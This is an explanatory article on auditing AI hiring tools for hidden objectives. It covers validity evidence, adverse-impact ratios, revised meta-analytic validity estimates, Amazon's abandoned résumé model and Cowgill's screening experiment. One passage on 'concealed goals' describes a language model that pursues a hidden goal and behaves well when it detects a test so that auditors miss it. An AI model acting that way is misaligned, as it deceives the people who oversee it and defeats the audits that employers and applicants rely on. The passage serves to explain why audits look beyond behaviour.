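# Do AI hiring systems select for job performance? What personnel selection science says about auditing them for hidden objectives

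## What a hidden objective is in a hiring system, and how selection science tests for one

An AI hiring system is software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, often before anyone at the employer has looked at them. Employers buy these systems to find people who will do the job well. Personnel selection science, a branch of industrial psychology, studies whether interviews, tests and other selection methods find those people, and whom they exclude. Researchers tested selection tools for decades before any of the tools used machine learning, and most of what they learned also applies to AI systems. An AI score, like a typing test score, may or may not predict how well someone will do the job. If it doesn't, it may still track something else, such as resemblance to current staff, a polished résumé or the tastes of past recruiters.

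### One applicant's path

pymetrics, a company that sold game-based screening to large employers, gives an unusually clear view of how an automated screen works. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, running from December 2018 to December 2022.

Suppose someone applies for an analyst's job at a bank that uses the system. The bank sends her to the platform of the vendor, pymetrics, where she plays 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for that position converts the record of her play into a number between 0 and 1. The bank sees "recommend" if the number is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. (Some employers prefer finer bands, but the vendor advised the researchers to use this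 cutoff.) The bank then decides whom to interview. If she applies to another of the vendor's clients within 330 days, pymetrics reuses her stored results.

The average position drew 2,404 applications, and on average 41.8% of applications were marked "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, reasoning that nobody can read thousands of applications by hand. This assumption is reasonable at this volume. They note that in smaller pools, earlier work found that recruiters still short-listed applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

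At no point on this path does anyone watch the applicant do the job. The number has to stand in for that.

### How many employers use such tools

Sources usually say that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives this figure. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats it but rightly adds the word "allegedly".

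The number comes from a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, published by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. *Hidden Workers* surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020. Of these, 63% said their company had a recruitment management system, software that supports recruiters and can sort candidates automatically. In the United States it was 75%. The famous figure is the share of employers that used the system for a first round of filtering or ranking: 94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs. These must be percentages of the companies that had a system, since more than a third did not. As a share of all respondents, the figure for middle-skills jobs is about 59% (94% of 63%).

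The 90% figure could also include executives whose companies used only simple filters. Among employers whose systems ranked or filtered middle-skills candidates, 48% filtered out people with a gap of more than six months in their employment history, which takes one line of ordinary code. The figure is a poor guide to how many US employers use AI screening now, because it is old, covers three countries, leaves out companies without a system and includes simple filters.

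More recent figures are much lower. SHRM, an association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. HR departments used AI in 39% of their organizations, and used it for recruiting in 27%. The 27% includes uses such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so it overstates how many organizations screen applicants with AI. But 60% of the largest organizations used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones, and large organizations presumably receive more applications. The share of applicants who go through an automated screen is therefore probably higher than the share of employers who use one.

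Nearly 80% of hiring managers in a 2026 survey by the careers company Resume Genius used AI somewhere in recruitment, but only 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

### What the score should predict, and what the model learns

The *criterion* is the outcome a selection tool is meant to predict, usually some measure of job performance such as a supervisor's rating after a year. The *predictor* is whatever the employer uses to choose among applicants, such as a test, an interview, or the bank's number between 0 and 1. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between the two, and runs from -1 to 1. At 0, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, and at 1, the score would put applicants in exactly the order of their later performance.

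Real coefficients are far below 1, but even a modest one can improve hiring. If the coefficient is 0.3 and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform 0.3 standard deviations above average. If the employer hires the top fifth by score, those hires' scores average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is therefore 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 standard deviations above that of applicants hired at random. This puts the average hire at roughly the 66th percentile of applicants in performance instead of the 50th, a gain worth a significant amount of money over hundreds of hires.

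It looks worse for the individual applicant. About 60 in 100 applicants who score above the median will perform better than the median, but so will about 40 in 100 of those who score below it. An employer who rejects the bottom half therefore turns away many people who would have done well, and will normally never find out. Employers can calculate a coefficient only for people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants (a distortion known as range restriction).

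Squaring the correlation of 0.3 gives 0.09, so only 9% of the variation in scores goes together with variation in performance. The other 91% may be noise or something systematic that has nothing to do with the work, and the coefficient alone does not show which.

In machine learning, a *training label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to reproduce. It is often something easier to obtain than the criterion. For each client, pymetrics used game results from at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and results from random people in its own database as negative examples. The model therefore learned to distinguish people who hold the job from people in general. Employers could bring the label closer to performance by choosing their best staff as the examples, and this choice was their main influence on the model. But the comparison was still between good employees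 and random people, so anything that sets the two groups apart can raise a score, whether or not it helps anyone do the work.

### Three meanings of "hidden objective"

A hidden objective is a target that a model's scores serve and that is different from the one its users were told about. People use the phrase for situations that otherwise have little in common, and an auditor who confuses them will look for the wrong evidence.

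The most common case is a *declared proxy*. A proxy is something that correlates with the criterion, or with its recorded measure, and that a model tracks in its place. It is declared when the vendor's technical documents openly name it as the target. "Resembles our current employees" is one example. Simple filters use proxies too. Fuller and colleagues found that most recruiting systems use a college degree or a precisely described skill as a stand-in for things like work ethic. Even if no one lies, the employer can hear that the system finds good workers while the documents describe something else. To find a declared proxy, an auditor reads how the vendor chose the training label, then checks the label against performance records. Employers may already suspect that the two don't match well. Of those with a recruitment management system, 88% told Fuller and colleagues that their process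 screened out qualified high-skills candidates for failing to match the exact criteria in the job description.

An *undeclared feature* is harder to find because it isn't documented. The model gives weight to some property of the application that nobody chose and that the vendor may not know about. In an example that Bommasani and colleagues cite from earlier research, listing softball on a résumé hints at the applicant's gender. A model can learn to use such hints just because they correlated with the label in the training data. To find an undeclared feature, the auditor has to test the scores, either by submitting two applications that differ only in the suspect feature (a *paired test*) or by checking across many applicants whether the score rises and falls with that feature.

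Another kind of hidden objective is the *concealed goal*, which a model represents internally and acts on while behaving in ways that keep users from noticing. AI safety researchers usually mean this kind when they say "hidden objective." It requires a much more capable system than a classifier that sorts game results, but a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, may be capable enough. Good behavior during an audit is weak evidence against a concealed goal, since a model that has one may behave well precisely when it detects a test. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal workings and training history.

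The definition above is about what the scores serve, so a hidden objective doesn't have to be a concealed goal. The word "objective" does suggest a conspiracy, which fits most hiring software badly, since a formula that rewards softball has no intentions. But concealment makes no difference to the rejected applicant, or to the employer who paid for a prediction of performance and got something else. Declared proxies and undeclared features need no intent on anyone's part, and evidence of one of them is not evidence that a model is concealing a goal.

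### Three kinds of validity evidence

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, accept three kinds of evidence that a selection tool is valid.

*Criterion-related validity* is the most direct kind of evidence. An employer records applicants' scores, hires some of them, and a year later correlates the scores of those it hired with their job performance. In a quicker version, the employer tests existing staff and correlates their scores with their current performance ratings. In both versions, the correlation is called a validity coefficient.

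A tool has *content validity* when it is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test for a typist more or less obviously is. A game about inflating balloons doesn't sample a typist's work, so an employer would need some other kind of evidence to justify using it for that job.

*Construct validity* is evidence that a score measures the trait it is named after. A vendor's score for "planning ability", for example, should agree with established tests of planning and shouldn't depend much on how quickly the applicant's phone responds. The employer must also have reason to think that planning matters in the job. Bommasani and colleagues cite critics who doubt that gameplay can predict success at work, but they did not test validity themselves. Their data include millions of scores and recommendations but no record of later job performance.

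The terms mean different things in different fields. Castleman and colleagues, who are computer scientists, report what they call "criterion validity" for language models that read résumés. They build pairs of résumés in which one candidate has strictly more of the qualifications in the job advertisement, and count how often the model picks that candidate. This is a sensible minimum, and they say that passing is necessary but not sufficient. However, the test doesn't involve anyone's performance in a job. If the advertisement asked for qualifications that don't predict performance, a model could pick correctly every time and still have a validity coefficient near zero.

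Criterion-related evidence is weak when the criterion measures performance poorly, and employers rarely have a clean measure. A firm that judges its sales staff by revenue favors those with richer territories. This is *criterion contamination*, which means the measure reflects things other than performance. A call center that counts calls per hour but ignores whether callers' problems were solved has *criterion deficiency*, because its measure leaves out part of what the job requires.

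Criterion contamination is most harmful when it also affects the predictor. Suppose supervisors give kinder ratings to graduates of their own university, and a model trained on those supervisors' past choices gives the same graduates higher scores. The shared bias raises the correlation between scores and ratings, known as the validity coefficient, and the employer takes this as proof that the tool works. A criterion-related study cannot expose a hidden objective that also affects the criterion. The best remedy is a second measure that the supervisors don't control, such as error counts, or a fresh rating by someone who doesn't know where the employee studied.

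### Who gets through: the impact ratio

Most audits of hiring systems measure *adverse impact*, not whether a tool predicts performance. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whatever the employer intended. The standard measure of it is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

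Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the system selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this system would warrant scrutiny.

A low ratio can arise by chance when the groups are small, so analysts usually add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, calculated as if both groups had the same underlying rate, and require a result of at least 1.96. In the example, the difference is 0.18 and the standard error is about 0.071, which gives 2.55. With only 50 men and 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the test would give 1.80, which is not statistically significant.

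The result also depends on which applicants the calculation includes. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Combining the two jobs in one calculation can hide the disparity. The federal guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job.

*Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, discussed how these requirements may apply to AI tools. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the 1978 guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. These legal developments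 don't affect how the impact ratio is calculated, and auditors elsewhere use it too.

### Why neither number implies the other

Passing a bias audit doesn't show that a hiring system selects for job performance, though people can easily mistake it for evidence that the system works. The audit's impact ratio compares selection rates between groups, whereas a validity coefficient measures whether selection predicts performance.

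A hiring system can have similar selection rates across groups without selecting for job performance. If an employer chose applicants by lottery, every group's impact ratio would be close to 1 with enough applicants, but the validity coefficient would be 0. A model that selects for polished résumés could also have impact ratios close to 1, if polish is spread evenly across the groups. Calculating selection rates by sex or race would not reveal what the model was selecting for.

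A test that predicts performance can also fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose two groups' average scores on such a test differ by a bit less than half a standard deviation. If the cutoff passes 60% of the higher-scoring group, it passes about 42% of the other group, which gives the same ratio of 0.70 as before. If the cutoff is so high that only 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, the ratio drops to about 0.41. If it is low enough that 90% pass, the ratio rises to about 0.88 and the test satisfies the rule. The validity coefficient across all applicants is the same in all three cases, because the scores and the people haven't changed. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a tool is useless, though it is a good reason to demand evidence that the tool predicts performance.

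US law has made that demand depend on the ratio. When the agencies published their guidelines in the Federal Register (1978), they explained that a selection procedure with no adverse impact generally does not violate Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII therefore generally allows an employer whose ratios show no adverse impact to use a tool that does not predict job performance. Castleman and colleagues observe that most studies of language models in hiring test for fairness and overlook validity. Employers have a financial reason to check validity themselves, but 56% of the HR professionals SHRM surveyed said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

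## How the best-known validity estimates were revised

Employers need a benchmark to interpret a validity coefficient of, say, 0.3. For more than twenty years, the usual one was Schmidt and Hunter (1998), *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which ranked 19 selection methods by how well they predict job performance. It had more than 6,500 citations by 2023. Many of its estimates now look too high, largely because researchers applied a standard statistical correction to studies where it wasn't appropriate.

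### The old ranking and the new one

Schmidt and Hunter drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Work sample tests, in which applicants carry out part of the job, had the highest validity, at 0.54. General mental ability tests, which measure reasoning and learning ability, had a validity of 0.51. So did structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers on a common scale. Schmidt and Hunter nevertheless treated mental ability as the main predictor and reported how much validity each other method added to it.

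In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, went back through the meta-analyses behind the ranking, added newer ones and recalculated. Most estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews came first. A follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new figures side by side:

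| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 | Black–White difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
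| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 | 0.32 |

Biodata are questionnaires about an applicant's past. "Empirically keyed" means developers weight each answer by how well it correlated with performance in earlier data, which makes this the traditional method most similar to a machine-learning model. Validity falls below the "low end" in about one setting in ten. The last column gives the gap between White and Black average scores in standard deviations.

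Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a badly designed interview can do worse than an ordinary ability test. The figure for integrity tests is the average of two meta-analytic estimates, 0.44 and 0.18, and attempts to explain the gap have failed. The estimate for work samples fell because a newer meta-analysis replaced a review from the 1970s, not because of the disputed correction.

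### Range restriction

The disputed correction is for range restriction, which is a real problem. Suppose a bank tests all its applicants and hires the top half by score. A year later it correlates scores with performance, but only among the people it hired. Their scores run from fair to excellent instead of from terrible to excellent, and the standard deviation is 60% of the applicants'. Everything else that affects performance, such as health or a good manager, varies as much as before. Test scores therefore account for less of the difference in performance among employees, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants.

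The standard correction needs two numbers. One is r, the correlation among the hires. The other is u, the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires' standard deviation. The corrected correlation is

r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula comes from splitting the variance in performance into the part that scores account for and the part they don't. If the total variance among hires is set to 1, these parts are r² and 1 − r². Among applicants, scores are spread u times as widely, so the first part grows to r²u² while the second stays the same. The total becomes 1 + r²(u² − 1), and the corrected correlation is the square root of the first part's share of it. This assumes that, at every score level, an extra point predicts the same gain in performance and performance varies equally around that trend.

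If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, the numerator is 0.375, the denominator is 1.038, and the corrected value is about 0.36. If u is only 1.1, the corrected value is about 0.27. Depending on u, the correction therefore raises the validity estimate by almost half or by less than a tenth.

### Why earlier reviews corrected too much

The bank's study of its applicants was *predictive*. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were *concurrent*, meaning they tested existing staff, which is quicker. Employers had hired those staff by some other method, so hiring narrowed the range of their test scores only to the extent that the test correlates with that method.

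The effect is usually small. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection method were around 0.5. If an employer hires the top 30% by interview, and interview scores correlate at 0.5 with a mental ability test, the hires' ability scores are still 90% as spread out as the applicants'. That makes u about 1.1, compared with 1.67 when the bank hired the top half on the test itself.

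Concurrent studies test current employees rather than applicants, so only predictive studies can directly supply u. Meta-analysts averaged u across the few studies that reported it and applied that average to every study. A European meta-analysis of ability tests had u for 20 of 120 studies, and 78% of the studies used current employees. Applying the average u and correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62.

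Researchers had calculated some of those u values from hiring rates instead of measuring them, assuming that the employer had chosen people on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against admissions data from 174 US colleges, which included applicants' SAT scores. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which implies a u of 1.54 under this method. The actual average was 1.2, because colleges also consider other factors.

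Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 for mental ability came from studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction, with u at 1.5, raised it to 0.51. But Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled employees from many jobs and used the spread of their scores instead. People who apply for the same job are more alike than the whole workforce, so this inflated u. Sackett and colleagues find a u of 1.5 implausible because it would require nearly all these employers to have hired on something that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test.

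Their own rule was to correct for range restriction only when they had a credible estimate of u. Some restriction almost always exists, so making no correction is also an error, but probably a small one. When they assumed the most restriction they considered plausible, their estimates rose by 0.02 on average and by 0.04 at most.

### The critics' case

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, gave a reason to expect such conditions. Employers select for mental ability even when they never test it, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, and both are related to ability. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. The staff in any one occupation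 may therefore be much more alike in ability than its applicants.

The original team replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) that they favor correction whenever the necessary data exist. They accept that range restriction can be large in a concurrent study, but consider the conditions for this uncommon. By their calculations, the old hiring method must correlate above 0.7 with the new test, and the employer must have hired 10% of applicants or fewer.

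Critics also objected that concurrent and predictive studies find similar correlations, which suggests similar range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, pointed out that this comparison combines predictive studies where the employer hired on the test scores with those where the employer ignored them. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues had separated the two. As the revision predicts, the average correlation for ability tests was lowest where the employer hired on the scores, at 0.26. It was 0.30 where the employer ignored them and 0.34 in concurrent studies.

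Sackett and colleagues' best evidence comes from a later batch of Employment Service studies, which covers about 38,000 people, roughly as many as the first. When they repeated Hunter's method on it, and allowed for the fact that applicants to one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole, they got a u of 1.06 instead of 1.5. The older batch supports them less, since the figures that other researchers had extracted again from the original technical reports imply a u of about 1.16 with the same allowance. By the formula above, that would raise the revised estimate for the older studies from 0.32 to about 0.37. The critics are therefore probably right that those studies need some correction, but 0.51 is much further from 0.37 than 0.32 is.

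Kulikowski's other objection concerns job complexity. Ability tests predict performance better in more complex jobs, and the old estimate of 0.51 covered only jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new 0.31 covers all kinds. He argues that the two therefore can't be fairly compared. Sackett and colleagues had defended the choice in 2022 by noting that the estimates for other methods also mix all kinds of jobs, so a ranking should treat ability tests the same way. That is a good defense of the ranking, but Kulikowski has a point about the size of the drop. For the medium-complexity studies alone, removing the range correction lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.36. The remaining 0.05 of the drop comes from adding other jobs and other datasets, so 0.31 isn't the right estimate for an employer hiring for complex work.

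Kulikowski also argues on practical grounds that a manager can buy an ability test that has already been evaluated, while "structured interview" covers many different procedures that someone has to design well.

Newer data have lowered the estimate for ability tests further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis that Sackett also worked on, pooled 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, and the corrected one 0.22. Critics of an earlier version objected that recent studies often aim to show the value of a rival method and might be biased against ability tests. The team compared studies with and without that aim and found no difference in validity. They suspect the estimate fell because work has changed. The older data came largely from manufacturing, and supervisors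 now also judge teamwork, which cognitive ability predicts less well.

The dispute continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, September 2025) argued again for using the tests in hiring and admissions.

### Validity and Black–White score differences

The drop for ability tests matters so much because they also have the largest Black–White difference of any method in the table, 0.79 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that passes half of White applicants passes about 21% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.43, far below the four-fifths rule's 0.8. For structured interviews, with a difference of 0.23, the same calculation gives 0.82. (Some of the differences in the table come from current employees instead of applicants, so these ratios are rough.)

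The revised estimates shrank the validity–diversity trade-off that employers thought they faced. If ability tests predicted performance best, dropping them would mean hiring worse workers, and keeping them would mean rejecting far more Black applicants. Sackett and colleagues recalculated the trade-off for a combination of six methods: ability tests, structured interviews, biodata, integrity tests, conscientiousness questionnaires and situational judgment tests, which ask applicants how to handle a problem at work. Leaving out the ability test cut the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones.

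*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) found a similar result across many combinations of selection methods. Dropping ability tests generally reduced validity little or not at all and substantially reduced adverse impact. Employers still had to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, though less than researchers used to think. An employer that defends a tool's adverse impact as necessary for accuracy should therefore show that it compared the tool with other combinations.

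### How much rests on supervisors' ratings

In most of these studies, "job performance" means a supervisor's rating. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that most of what the field knows about which methods work is based on such ratings, and that most of Schmidt and Hunter's data is too.

Researchers measure the reliability of ratings by asking two supervisors to rate the same employees and correlating the results. Older meta-analyses mostly used an average reliability of 0.52 or 0.60. At 0.60, 40% of the variation in ratings is specific to the individual rater or due to chance. Counts of output can be much more reliable than ratings. In a study of supermarket cashiers, items scanned per minute in one week correlated at 0.80 with the same measure in another week, and a four-week average had a reliability of 0.95.

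*An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and estimated reliability at 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs. It advised researchers to stop using one average for all jobs. An earlier version had estimated 0.61 for nonmanagerial jobs and 0.46 for managers, whose work is presumably harder to judge.

Researchers correct for unreliable ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed 0.25 becomes 0.32 if reliability is 0.60, and 0.35 if it is 0.52. Corrected validity rises as agreement between supervisors falls, so a vendor can report a higher figure by assuming that ratings are less reliable. Sackett and colleagues chose 0.60 partly because it is the more cautious estimate.

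The correction removes only disagreement between raters. If both supervisors favor the same irrelevant quality, their ratings agree, and the shared bias is counted as reliable performance. This is a form of criterion contamination. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, give the example of likability, which can raise both interview scores and performance ratings. Some of the structured interview's lead may come from this, since likability has less chance to affect scores on a job knowledge test.

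Cucina and Hayes, two of the critics, suggested that supervisors' overall ratings also miss part of performance, because mental ability predicts how well people aim and fire a handgun better than it predicts those ratings. Sackett and colleagues accepted this possibility and limited their conclusions to overall ratings. They still regard ability tests as the best available predictor of success in training, though researchers had not yet rechecked the training figures for the same overcorrection.

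### Reading a vendor's validity figure

The same study can yield very different validity estimates. Suppose a vendor tests a client's current staff and finds a correlation of 0.25 with supervisors' ratings. Assuming the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the vendor corrects the correlation to 0.35. It then takes a u of 1.5 from published studies of applicants and advertises a validity of 0.48. An auditor who assumes a reliability of 0.60 and a u of 1.1 gets 0.35 from the same data. Both used accepted formulas, but the vendor's u came from people who were selected differently from the client's staff.

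An auditor should therefore ask for the uncorrected coefficient first, and then for the source of each correction. A large correction for range restriction can be justified when the client is replacing one vendor's test with a similar one, because the old test has already narrowed the range of scores among current staff, and a study of those staff will understate the new test's validity. To check, Sackett and colleagues suggest also giving the new test to a group of applicants, without using their scores to hire, and comparing the spread of their scores with that of current staff. If nobody has done this, they recommend leaving the figure uncorrected for range restriction and telling the client that it is probably too low.

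How performance was defined matters just as much. Hough and Oswald cite a situational judgment test of interpersonal skills that predicted performance in medical schools focused on patient care but not in those focused on basic science. A vendor that had studied only the patient-care schools could have reported a good validity coefficient, but a basic-science school would have gained nothing by buying the test.

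The revised averages also don't show how well AI tools work, because the 2022 review covered only older methods. Many readers asked how game-based tests and automatically scored video interviews compare. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues replied that they hoped there would soon be enough studies to tell. A vendor that quotes 0.42 for structured interviews to support its automated interview is citing evidence about human interviewers, and still has to show that its own scores predict performance.

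## Models trained on past hiring decisions: Amazon's abandoned tool and two studies of résumé screening

Few employers have good records of how well their staff perform, but nearly all have records of whom they interviewed and hired. Developers often train screening tools on these hiring records. The best-known model built from an employer's own recruitment files is one that Amazon abandoned.

### What Reuters reported about Amazon

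The public account of Amazon's tool comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). In 2014 Amazon began building software to find promising candidates and score their résumés from one to five stars. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

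By 2015 Amazon had noticed that scores for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They gave little weight to common programming skills but favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers use more often. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in some other way.

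The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and by early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its output.

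### What later accounts added

Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes Amazon's decision to the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources described that risk but attributed the shutdown to the tool's nearly random results. By their account, the tool would have been useless even if it had treated men and women identically.

People also often make assumptions about the training label, the outcome a model learns to predict. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumed that the models were reproducing Amazon's existing workforce. But Dastin reported only that they learned from patterns in submitted résumés. He did not report what outcome they predicted, if any.

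If the models predicted who was hired, a male majority among applicants can't by itself explain the penalty. Suppose Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women. The word "women's" on a résumé would then not have helped predict whether an applicant was hired, and a model would have learned to penalize it only by chance in a small sample. If the models instead scored how closely a résumé resembled past résumés, a male majority would be enough to explain the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't prove that Amazon's recruiters had discriminated, though they may have.

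### How a label imports past choices

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways to turn hiring records into training labels. Some developers predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant. Others predict whether the employer would hire the applicant, and count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Both methods can use every application on file, but they treat applicants whom recruiters wrongly rejected as negative examples.

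A model trained on past hiring decisions selects for job performance only as far as the recruiters did. Li and colleagues quote a recruiter at an elite firm from an earlier ethnographic study: "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love." If many past recruiters felt this way, the model will score squash players higher. The hiring records don't show how well squash players did the work, so adding more such records won't correct the preference. Li and colleagues also mention an audit of a résumé model that most favored the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

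Training on current employees, as pymetrics did, has a similar weakness, since someone once chose them too.

### Why deleting sex leaves its proxies

Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not remove the penalty for women whose résumés reveal it. Suppose an employer has records of 800 men and 200 equally qualified women, and its recruiters hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. A model given each applicant's sex predicts exactly those rates. If the developer deletes sex but 20 of the women have the word "women's" on their résumés, the model still predicts 5% for those 20. It predicts 9.1% for everyone else, including the other 180 women, because the employer hired 80 men and 9 women out of the remaining 980 people.

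The developer can also delete "women's", but a college or a sport may give the same information. Amazon's models could use 50,000 terms, and few people would think to put "executed" on a list of gendered words. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) points out that deleting the group label changes nothing if the remaining features together identify the group perfectly. Usually they identify it only partly, and the effect of deleting the label is hard to predict. An auditor should therefore compare the model's scores for men and women, which requires a record of applicants' sex for testing, even if the model doesn't use it as an input.

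### Cowgill's experiment

The evidence so far suggests that a model can at best copy the recruiters whose decisions it was trained on. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested this in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications, using more than a million variables, most of them words on résumés. The label was whether the applicant received an offer. Applicants who were never interviewed therefore counted as failures, which is a kind of label Li and colleagues warn about.

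The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications over roughly a year, and estimated at least a 10% chance of an offer for about 800 of them. Half of these 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

About 80% of the first group were interviewed (the rest had withdrawn), compared with about 50% of the second. The additional 30% are people the algorithm approved but recruiters would have rejected. The first group received about 11 more offers per 100 applicants, and dividing these by the 30 additional interviews gives a success rate of 37% for these people. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than applicants both the algorithm and the recruiters had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. More of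 them came from less prestigious colleges or had no referral or previous experience.

The random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than the Amazon story, but the exact margins are provisional. The 2020 draft has placeholders for some of the comparisons, and Cowgill's May 2026 CV doesn't list the paper as published, under review or in progress (Cowgill, 2026). The experiment also can't show how many good engineers both the algorithm and the recruiters rejected.

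Recruiters agreed with 60% of the algorithm's picks when they judged them independently, but with 85% when they knew what the algorithm had recommended. This side result is relevant to employers who rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes.

### How a model can outperform its teachers

Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters' inconsistency works like an accidental experiment. A recruiter who prefers famous universities sometimes picks a graduate of an obscure one because of mood, weather or whim. If those graduates do well in interviews, the records will contain evidence against the recruiter's preference.

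Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two graduates to interview, one from an obscure university and the other from a famous one. Graduates of obscure universities would pass the interview 60% of the time and graduates of famous ones 20%, but the recruiter picks the obscure university's graduate only 30% of the time. In the records, 18% of graduates from obscure universities received an offer (0.3 × 0.6), compared with 14% from famous ones (0.7 × 0.2). A model that learns from these records will rank graduates of obscure universities first and choose them every time, which raises the interview pass rate from 32% to 60%.

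If the recruiter instead picks the obscure graduate only 20% of the time, the offer rates become 12% for the obscure graduate and 16% for the famous one, so the model always chooses the famous graduate. The pass rate falls from 28% under the recruiter to 20% under the model, because the model never picks the obscure graduates, who pass more often. In this example, the model favors the obscure graduate only if the recruiter picks that graduate more than 25% of the time. If obscure graduates passed only 30% of the time, that threshold would rise to 40%. The smaller their advantage, the more often the recruiter must pick them for the model to favor them.

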